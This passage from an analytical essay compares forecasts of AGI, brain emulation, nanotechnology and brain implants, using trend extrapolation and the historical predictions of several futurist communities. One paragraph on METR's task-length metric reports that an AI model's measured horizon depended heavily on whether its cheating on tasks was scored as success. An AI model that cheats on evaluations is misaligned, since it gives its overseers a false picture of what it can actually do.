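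*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any serious progress on emulation would probably contribute to AI. But the 2026 post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by less than a day. It attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and estimates that $100 million is about 7% of one year's spending on the relevant research. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year.

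This calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience. The most valuable part of emulation research would be discovering how brains learn, which is also the discovery most likely to help AI. A separate estimate in the post gives such a breakthrough a 20% chance per decade and assumes it would speed up AI by five years. That raises neuroscience's share of AI progress from 3% to 10%, but the expected effect of the $100 million is still less than three days. This average obscures a small chance of a much larger effect, which is what worries critics of emulation research.

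## Extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend, such as the price of solar panels or the length of the tasks AI can finish, until it reaches the level that counts as arrival. Researchers have tested this method on dozens of technologies, and it predicts the cost of existing products fairly well. If current trends continue, AI would reach plausible thresholds for AGI within about six years, while recording from a whole human brain would take at least fifty years to become possible. Both projections depend on how closely the measured quantity tracks the technology's arrival.

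### From a trend to an order

To forecast which of two technologies will arrive first, a forecaster chooses a metric and a threshold for each, fits a growth rate to each metric's past values, and estimates the range of dates when each metric might cross its threshold. The forecaster then uses the size and uncertainty of the gap between the two dates to calculate the chance that one technology comes first, as in the earlier example with bell curves.

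Most such forecasts use one of two formulas. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year:

cost after *t* years = *C* × e^(−*mt*)

Here *C* is the starting cost and *m* is the rate of improvement. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on experience instead of time:

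cost after *x* units = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

*B* is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number of units ever made, and *w* measures how fast manufacturers learn. Each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same percentage. For solar panels *w* is about 0.38, which means a 23% cut per doubling, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, because *m* then equals *w* × *g*. But under Wright's law, a funder can change which technology arrives first by paying for more production, while under Moore's law the extra production has no effect. For example, if solar production doubles every 2.6 years, Wright's law predicts that panels will get about 10% cheaper each year and take 11 years to match the price of a rival that costs a third as much. If production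 doubles only every 5.2 years, they will take 22 years.

### Testing the two laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They picked a date in the past, fitted each formula only to data from before it, and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, which explains why the two laws were so hard to tell apart.

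Errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecast was, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 a year. For solar electricity, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Extending the forecast by ten years widened the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of 27.

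Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of data for each. In their basic model, the squared error grows in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

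where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is now the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from measuring the average change wrongly. The second term is larger whenever *τ* exceeds *m*. A forecast that looks further ahead than its record looks back therefore depends mostly on whether the forecaster has the right growth rate.

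The actual errors grew the further ahead the forecast looked, as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years.

The test makes the method look better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no significant improvement. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Nuclear power, whose cost rose over the period, was among the 13.

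### Solar power against a cheaper rival

Farmer and Lafond also made what amounts to an order forecast by comparing solar panels with an imaginary technology that cost a third as much and was not improving on average. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and were getting about 10% cheaper each year. Closing a threefold gap at that rate takes 11 years, so solar had an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. If the rival's price never changes, their formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years and 78% after 20.

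Their method's central forecast for the price of solar panels in 2024 was 27 cents per watt, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.25. Panels sold for around 10 cents per watt on the world market that year, well below the central forecast but within the range. Solar would easily have beaten the imaginary rival.

Extending the trend in solar *production* worked much worse. Farmer and Lafond's simple extrapolation implied that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of global electricity, and a far smaller share of all energy. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. A forecaster who defines arrival as wide use therefore has a less reliable trend to extrapolate than one who defines it as a low price.

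### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known AI trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its metric, the "time horizon". METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works, so a system with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in one hour.

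In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can do has doubled about every 6.5 months (196.5 days) since 2019. Recent growth is faster. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

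A date for AGI also requires a threshold, and there are several plausible choices. These projections start from 40 hours in November 2026:

| Threshold | Human working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's project | 167 hours | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
| A year's project | 2,000 hours | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 hours | Early 2030 | Late 2032 |

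Even the slowest combination gives a date 18 years before the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. The reported horizon of a working week is at the upper end of the forecast range, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

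The growth rate seems to be more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Scoring rules can change a horizon even more. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

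Fast growth reduces the effect of these errors on forecast dates. A 24-fold error in the horizon is about 4.6 doublings, which shifts the date by less than a year and a half at the current pace.

### Why the AGI threshold is disputed

An AI that can finish year-long software projects might still be a poor manager, nurse or plumber. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people METR times are new to each project, so they are slower than employees who know it well. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most jobs lack.

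Horizons in other fields can be far shorter than in software. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because AI systems processed images poorly. One 2025 model had a real-world horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. If AI improves as fast at screen-based tasks as at software tasks, the 40- to 100-fold gap adds only about two years to the forecast date. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but nobody has shown that AI will improve as quickly at physical work.

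*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI to argue that the gap between tests and real work is growing. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's trend were 33 times longer than those the same models could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those inside Google. A constant gap of that size would delay the date when models reach a given task length by about a year and a half. But the length of tasks that models could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep growing and a fixed correction won't be enough.

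Naam's comparison also has a weakness, because some requests in real work may be impossible to fulfill. If more than a fifth are, no system can reach 80% success. The internal figures still matter because they measure something much closer to the economic definition of AGI.

Another reason for doubt is that AI may improve more slowly at work that requires judgement than at programming, because developers train AI most effectively where a computer can check the answer. In METR's November update, AI systems tried to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar trial at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks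 AI progress. The group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work to see whether they could do its staff's jobs, and concluded "not yet".

Some forecasters prefer a narrower threshold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They chose this threshold because such a system could speed up the rest of AI research, so AGI in the broader sense might soon follow. An AI could reach it without being able to do physical work such as plumbing, but it would still need the judgement that research relies on heavily.

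Broader metrics have no obvious threshold. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, but no score on it corresponds to AGI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper problem, which is that nobody knows whether a point on an AI scale always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on its scale. A trend that looks straight on such a chart might therefore be curved on a better one.

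Epoch AI also tracks the inputs to AI. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. Stewart (2026) reports in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. A price trend shows when an existing AI ability will become cheap, but not when AI will gain a new one.

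### Recording from brains

The longest-running trend in neuroscience is the growth in the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (2011) that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,000 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion would take about 26 doublings, or 195 years.

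Electrodes can record about 1,000 neurons at once, and newer methods using fast microscopes can record about 10,000, according to *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms*. At the old trend's rate, that tenfold increase would take 25 years. *From calcium imaging to graph topology* reports that researchers can record about 80% of all neurons in young zebrafish, which are small and transparent. That is roughly 80,000 cells.

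Progress may also have accelerated. The hundredfold speed-up in data collection since 2008 that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes implies a doubling every 2.6 years. This is a different metric, since it combines the number of neurons with how often researchers measure them, but it gives a rough idea of a faster pace:

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Years at the 2011 pace | Years at the faster pace |
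|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons (electrodes) | 26.4 | 195 | 69 |
| 10,000 neurons (microscopes) | 23.0 | 170 | 60 |
| 80,000 neurons (young zebrafish) | 20.0 | 148 | 52 |

The bottom row is too optimistic for people because light cannot pass through a human brain as it does through a young fish. But nobody will need to record every neuron if software can learn to predict activity from structure.

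More recordings might not help much either. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology might advance even faster than computing and make data so plentiful that interpreting it would become the bottleneck. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* describes an early sign of this, in that software for identifying which neuron produced each electrical signal had improved more slowly than the electrodes.

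For brain-computer integration, the nearest equivalent is the number of electrodes in a human implant. The first patient in the BrainGate trial received about 100 in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 in 2024. The number therefore doubled about every six years, although two points are too few to estimate an error band. *Recording Strategies for High Channel Count, Densely Spaced Microelectrode Arrays* likens the growth in recorded neurons to Moore's law, but that comparison covers laboratory probes as well as medical devices.

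Nobody knows how many electrodes it would take to extend a healthy person's thinking. At this pace, implants would reach 10,000 electrodes in the mid-2040s and a million in the 2080s. Better software might get more from the same electrodes, so implants could reach the threshold before either date. The number of electrodes might also not be the limit.

### AGI against emulation

For emulation, the price of computing is a better-measured trend than the number of recorded neurons. The price trend implied that a $1 billion project could run a fairly detailed human emulation in about 2049, 22 years from now. If AGI means career-length tasks and the 3.6-month doubling continues, AGI will arrive in just over three years. AI progress would have to be nearly seven times slower than that on average for emulation to arrive as soon as AGI.

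The chance of such a slowdown is about 0.3% if one standard deviation of error in the growth rate is a factor of two, and about 4% if it is a factor of three. The calculation treats the 2049 date as certain, which favours emulation in one way, because emulation needs more than computing power. The larger uncertainty is whether a system that can finish career-length software tasks would be AGI, and the error band on the growth rate doesn't include it.

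### Nanotechnology has no yardstick

This comparison cannot include molecular nanotechnology because researchers have no agreed metric for it. Finding units that keep their meaning over time is, according to Farmer and Lafond, a "ubiquitous problem in forecasting technological progress". Electricity is easy to measure because a kilowatt-hour in 1950 was the same as one today. Televisions are harder because their quality has changed so much. A general assembler is harder still because no one has built even a poor one, so there is no cost or speed to track.

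The number of atoms that researchers have deliberately positioned is a closer measure of progress toward atom-by-atom manufacturing than the size of features on computer chips. Chip features have a long record, but chipmakers etch and deposit material in bulk. IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and a Dutch team stored about 8,000 bits in the positions of single chlorine atoms in 2016, which is a doubling every 3.4 years. A one-gram carbon object contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so building one would take another 62 doublings, or more than 200 years at that rate.

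This forecast is nearly worthless, because the number of atoms placed might double every few days or hours once a machine can build copies of itself. Almost everything depends on when somebody builds the first such machine, and the number of atoms placed by hand is very weak evidence of when that will happen.

### Missing steps and tested records

The same problem affects every technology that has not arrived yet. The backtests covered only products already on sale, so they tested how well the two laws predict the price of an existing product, but not how well any trend predicts a first arrival. Wright's law also cannot be applied until someone has made the first unit.

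Trends can also change when their causes do. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advises forecasters to consider what drove a trend before extending it. AI companies have made rapid gains through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once this training takes up a sizeable share of the companies' computing budgets, though its median estimate is still three years to AGI. Growth could instead accelerate if AI speeds up AI research.

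Defenders of trends can argue that expert opinion has the same blind spots and is harder to check. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of breakthrough technologies had done poorly, and suggested that watching for rapid, measured improvement might work better. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen.

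Extrapolating a trend also gives forecasters predictions they can check early. If the recent pace continues, AI should be able to finish month-long software projects by mid-2027. If it can't, forecasters will have good reason to predict later dates for the milestones that follow, years before anyone can check a survey's forecast of 2050 or 2125.

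## What three communities expected and what happened

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only if someone is already measuring the technology's progress. Long before anyone had such measurements, enthusiasts were forecasting transformative technologies from theory and arguing about which would come first. Three communities left especially clear records: advocates of nanotechnology, the transhumanists who founded much of the early AI safety movement, and people who hoped to merge with machines. Several of their best-known members expected nanotechnology before human-level AI, but by December 2026 AI was far ahead.

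### Nanotechnology circles

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book's central idea was the assembler, a machine that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler expected assemblers and AI to speed each other up. Design software would handle systems too complex for human engineers, and assemblers would build computers about a million times faster than a brain.

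Drexler later put a date on these ideas. In 1993 he told *Wired* that devices would shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, and that a million 1993 supercomputers could then fit in a pocket, according to a record kept by Elon University. A good phone in 2015 had roughly the power of a handful of those supercomputers.

In 1995, *Wired* asked five experts when several milestones in nanotechnology would arrive. Two of the milestones were an assembler and a computer made of molecular parts:

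| Expert | Assembler | Molecular computer |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley, chemist | 2000 | 2100 |
| Robert Birge, chemist | 2005 | 2040 |
| J. Storrs Hall, computer scientist | 2010 | 2010 |
| Eric Drexler | 2015 | 2017 |
| Donald Brenner, materials scientist | 2025 | 2040 |
| Average | 2011 | 2041 |

All five dates predicted for an assembler have passed, and no one has built one. The experts probably had different machines in mind. Drexler's assembler could build a molecular computer almost at once, so he predicted the two inventions only two years apart, while Smalley predicted them a century apart. In 2001 Smalley, who had given the earliest date for an assembler, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers of Drexler's kind could never work.

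*The coming AI phase change* (2016) describes a similar *Wired* poll from 1996, which predicted a robot like C-3PO, the talking android from *Star Wars*, for 2047. The two polls put the assembler 36 years before the robot. The comparison is unfair to AI, since C-3PO needs a body as well as a mind, but it shows how near nanotechnology seemed.

Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog *Next Big Future*, also thought nanotechnology would come first. Other advocates avoided the comparison. In a 2005 newsletter on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, nanotechnology specialists wrote that they were not experts on AGI and could not say how soon it would arrive, if ever, but felt safe predicting general-purpose molecular manufacturing. People who predict a date only for their own technology, and who share the optimism that specialists showed in Delphi surveys, will tend to make that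 technology seem likely to arrive first.

Hall disagreed with Wang about the order. In 2009 he was president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. In the institute's *Nanotech and AI*, he guessed that "real" AI was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that. He had given the same order shortly before. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, he also explained that both fields lacked autogeny, the ability of a technology to help build its own successors. For example, a satnav would have amazed an AI researcher in the 1960s, but owning one doesn't help anybody build the next AI.

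In 2009, Hall expected AI in about 2019 and nanotechnology in about 2029. The date for AI was too early, because no AI system in 2019 could do much to build a better one. By late 2026, AI was writing much of the code at the companies that develop it, which comes close to Hall's test. No nanomachine yet helps to build others, and three years is very little time for one to appear. Hall therefore did better on the order than on the dates. His forecast for nanotechnology had also slipped, from 15 years away in 1995 to 20 years away in 2009.

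The closest thing to an assembler on sale in the 2020s is an instrument from Zyvex Labs, which grew out of a company founded in 1997 to build assemblers. It removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, mainly to help researchers make quantum devices. Drexler's forecast about automated design has proved much more accurate. Hall pointed out in 2009 that engineers already took automated design for granted, and researchers have since used AI to predict protein structures and design proteins, work that won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Drexler had proposed designed proteins in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machines. Nobody has completed the later steps or built even a crude general assembler.

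### The Extropians and early AI safety

The Extropians were transhumanists who hoped technology would remove the limits of human life, and in the 1990s they argued about it on an email list. In January 1999 one member, Bryan Moss, asked the others how the next few major technologies would turn out, with "no dates or predictions", which was close to asking for a pure order forecast. Yudkowsky (1999), who later helped found AI safety research, Brown (1999), Sandberg (1999) and Finney (1999) answered, and Moss (1999) replied last. All five replied within two days, in messages titled *Major Technologies* or *Re: Paths to Uploading*.

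| Author | What they expected | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Collaborative filtering, then "neurohacking" to improve thinking, then nanotechnology | Only the first arrived |
| Brown | AI without consciousness, limited nanotechnology, enhanced intelligence, then full nanotechnology and uploading close together | AI came first; the last three have not arrived |
| Sandberg | Nanotechnology merged with biotechnology, brain technologies, and a theory of complexity | Biotechnology advanced a great deal, the others much less |
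| Finney | Nanotechnology stays 20 years away, AI stays on the horizon, and the surprises come from elsewhere | Right about nanotechnology, and right about AI for about two decades |
| Moss | Complexity delays nanotechnology, and most AI works invisibly in the background | Right about nanotechnology, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI |

Collaborative filtering recommends things to people by finding others with similar tastes. Yudkowsky expected it to be as important as the computer and to put great stress on society. His prediction was too strong, but recommendation software became central to social media, and people have since blamed it for many social problems.

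The day after answering, Sandberg saw computing at the top of Brown's list and admitted that he had forgotten it (Sandberg 1999). He added that information technology could transform the world without any superhuman AI. Sandberg was one of the best-informed people on the mailing list, yet he had left out the eventual winner, perhaps because everyone was already using it.

Finney's rule of thumb was that long-predicted technologies tend to stay out of reach, while others arrive by surprise. Fusion, AI and space colonies had been predicted to be twenty years away since the 1950s, but the internet had arrived with little warning. The rule worked well for nanotechnology, but it can't be used to tell when a long-delayed technology is finally starting to work. Finney suggested that one surprise might be a pill that prevents ageing, perhaps by 2015.

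Yudkowsky left AI off the list of expected technologies but called it humanity's best hope. He expected nanotechnology to arrive before anyone could greatly enhance human intelligence, and thought its first uses would be entirely destructive. He considered the most likely disaster to be "grey goo", machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the Earth's surface. The only way he saw to prevent such a disaster was to build a self-improving AI first. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* records another of his forecasts from 1999, that a nanotechnology catastrophe would occur between 2003 and 2015.

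In August 1999, a correspondent called den Otter noticed a problem with Yudkowsky's dates, which were about 2015 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. Yudkowsky had also written that almost everything Drexler described would follow within a year of the first assembler. Den Otter asked why uploading would then take another 25 years. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he replied that 2040 assumed progress at current rates, without nanotechnology. With it, he expected these waits after the first assembler:

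- Military nanomachines: 3 months
- Defences against grey goo: 1 year
- A working lunar colony: 2 years
- Uploading: 4 years

If nanotechnology had arrived in 2015, uploading would have followed in 2019, a year before AI. The correction therefore reversed their order, though neither man remarked on it. Den Otter also couldn't find the 2040 date in the article Yudkowsky had cited for it. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the article described only how to map a brain's wiring. He still preferred AI, partly because programmers could develop it secretly on home computers, while uploading would need either a huge laboratory or nanotechnology.

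Yudkowsky's timetable for AI soon became even shorter. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he described how an open-source AI project could lead to superhuman intelligence. His announcement, *SITE* (2000), gave a target date of 2010 if work started soon. He marked much of the plan as obsolete after the Singularity Institute opened that July. In a later message, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he had expected. He also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of at least a thousand.

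*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues from early mistakes like these that Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI deserve less weight, though its author came to think that this conclusion needed a fuller defence. Yudkowsky was 19 in January 1999, and has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The errors are still useful evidence about predicting the order in which technologies arrive, since his main reason for rushing to build AI was that he expected nanotechnology to come first.

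The economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian, expected brain emulation to come first. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that if designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest problems people will ever face, computers would become as powerful as a brain long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Emulation needs only good models of the brain's small parts, so he compared it to moving a program to a new type of computer, which engineers can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in. He called the scenario "rather likely" but gave no date.

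Hanson later tried to measure how hard AI was. He asked researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own branch of AI had covered in the past twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10%. At a constant pace, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, and by 2016 he was known for expecting AI to need a couple more centuries. He still expected emulation to come first. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports his guess that it would be possible within a century.

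Hanson was right that nobody would work out how to write human-level intelligence by hand, but engineers found an alternative to copying a brain. They train neural networks on huge amounts of data, and the networks develop abilities that their makers don't fully understand. His central insight, that people could build a mind without understanding it, turned out to describe machine learning better than uploading. In his survey, he also assumed that progress would stay steady, but it sped up enormously.

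Emulation has moved much more slowly. In late 2026 researchers still have no convincing digital simulation of a worm, because they lack a good enough model of each small piece of a real brain. Hanson had assumed they would have such models.

### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose accuracy is so disputed, gave dates for a whole sequence of technologies. In 2006 *The Futurist* printed a summary alongside replies from other forecasters, which Tucker introduced in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. It ran as follows:

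| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Society feels the full effects of the genetic revolution | 2020 |
| Main breakthroughs in molecular nanotechnology | Around 2025 |
| AI that matches human intelligence | 2029 |
| Tiny robots in the brain that extend thinking | Around 2030 |
| Machine intelligence vastly exceeds biological intelligence | Mid-2040s |

Kurzweil asked whether the "chicken" (AI) or the "egg" (nanotechnology) would come first. He expected each field to help the other. AI could solve the remaining design problems in nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could supply faster computers and tiny robots that scan the brain in enough detail for programmers to copy its methods. He thought nanotechnology would arrive a few years before AI.

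Hall replied in the same issue that AI would arrive well before nanotechnology could scan brains neuron by neuron. He thought software might easily learn to teach itself within a decade, and he worried that companies would build such systems without human morals. In 2012, neural networks appeared that learned to recognise images far better than earlier software had. Kurzweil's route to AI depended on detailed brain scans, which AI developers never needed.

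John Smart, who studied accelerating change, questioned the biological part of Kurzweil's plan in the replies. He saw no realistic way to push people beyond their natural limits soon, because biology was too slow, too complex and too well defended by both the body and social custom. He expected better technologies to be available outside the body by the time anyone could do it, which amounts to a forecast that AI would overtake human enhancement.

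The genetic revolution has produced vaccines and gene therapies, but not the radically longer lives that Kurzweil expected. He also mentioned an implant that would release medicines from hundreds of tiny wells and might be on sale by 2008, but it had still not reached the market when another company bought its maker in 2019. His date for AI looks far better. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he was still predicting that AI would do everything a person can by 2029. By 2026, many experts considered that date reasonable or even late. However, in his 2024 book he moved his date for linking brains and computers into the 2030s, after AI.

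In April 2017 Elon Musk, who had recently co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the blog *Wait But Why* that the company hoped to sell a device for people with severe brain injuries in about four years. He thought people without disabilities might use one in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. In 2019 he hoped the company would implant its first patient by the end of 2020. It did so in January 2024. Most of the device's threads soon pulled out of the patient's brain, but engineers recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software.

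In January 2026 Neuralink reported that 21 people with severe paralysis were in its trials. The implant lets them control a computer or a robotic arm by thinking about moving. Other teams have restored speech. In 2023, researchers at Stanford enabled a woman with motor neurone disease to communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. These implants help people who have lost an ability, but no implant yet improves a healthy person's memory or reasoning, and there is no sign that one will by the end of 2027.

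Two other companies gave up on their original plans. Bryan Johnson founded Kernel in 2016 with $100 million of his own money to make an implant that would improve memory, but the company switched to a helmet that measures brain activity. Facebook announced in 2017 that people would soon type 100 words a minute with their brains, without surgery. In 2021 it dropped the headset it was developing for this and turned to a wristband that reads signals from nerves in the arm.

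### How far ahead AI is

The dated forecasts from the three communities can be compared directly:

| Forecast | Molecular nanotechnology | Human-level AI | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired* polls, 1995 and 1996 | 2011 | 2047 | Nanotechnology first by 36 years |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2015 | 2020 | Nanotechnology first by 5 years |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | 2025 | 2029 | Nanotechnology first by 4 years |
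| Hall, 2009 | 2029 | 2019 | AI first by 10 years |

The AI dates, which run from 2019 to 2047, were reasonable. Most current forecasts for AGI fall within or close to that range. Three of the four nanotechnology dates have passed, and the fourth is three years away. The forecasters got the order wrong mainly because they were much too optimistic about nanotechnology.

AGI has not arrived under the stricter definitions, but AI in late 2026 can do week-long software tasks and solve famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. None of the other three technologies has a working example yet, whether an assembler, an emulation of any animal that experts accept as faithful, or an implant that extends a healthy mind. AI is further ahead than a comparison of forecast dates suggests, because the remaining problem is to improve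 something that already works.

### What AI might bring next

Since AI is so far ahead, forecasters have turned to what it will bring next. The best-known attempt is "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. It describes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. Amodei thought this could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. AI has now met one of his criteria, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. Whether it has met the rest is less clear, since it still struggles with many jobs that have no checkable answer.

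Amodei expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expected limits to this speed-up because experiments on cells and animals take time, existing data are often poor, and laws and clinical trials cause delays. He thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle but would probably take longer than those 5 to 10 years. He therefore expected AI first, then cures for most diseases, then uploading. The most optimistic estimates put uploading only about a year after AGI, a shorter gap than his.

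Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, has looked more closely at physical technologies. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which makes them much more productive.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. The number of robots might at first double about once a year.
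3. Nanotechnology takes over, and machines that copy themselves multiply even faster, perhaps in days or weeks.

In this sequence, molecular nanotechnology comes after both AGI and capable robots. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a decade. They list atomically precise manufacturing and digital minds among the technologies that might arrive in that decade, so governments could have too little time between technologies to respond to each one in turn.

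The idea that AI would bring nanotechnology is much older than these essays. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* predicted that AI would begin to put significant pressure on the economy by 2030, which now looks cautious. It also predicted that AI engineers would greatly shorten the time needed to turn a laboratory nanomachine into a useful product.

These forecasts resemble Yudkowsky's 1999 list, which estimated how many months or years after the first assembler other technologies would arrive. Nobody can test such a list until the first technology arrives, and the assembler never did. Amodei's and Forethought's forecasts should be testable much sooner. Both have a stake in AI's importance, since Amodei sells AI and Forethought exists to study its effects. The broad order, with AI first, seems plausible because AI can already help with design and experiments in every other field.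 The order in which robots, nanotechnology and uploading would follow is much more speculative.

### Why the forecasts missed

One explanation is that money and talent moved to products that would sell sooner. Hall thought this had happened to both AI and nanotechnology. Each field began with a grand vision, then funding arrived, and most researchers turned to work that did little to advance it. The US government has spent more than $40 billion on nanotechnology since 2001, nearly all of it on materials, electronics, medicine and other work that doesn't aim at assemblers. Drexler himself later worked on AI, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

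AI went through the same diversion in the 1980s, when companies built "expert systems" that followed hand-written rules, but it recovered. Whether a field recovers may depend on whether its profitable work also helps with the original goal. Video game sales paid for the graphics chips that were later used to train neural networks, and chatbot sales now pay for better AI. Sales of stain-resistant fabrics and sunscreen do not pay for better assemblers. Medical implants fall in between, because they could lead to enhancement, but each step has to pass safety tests on patients.

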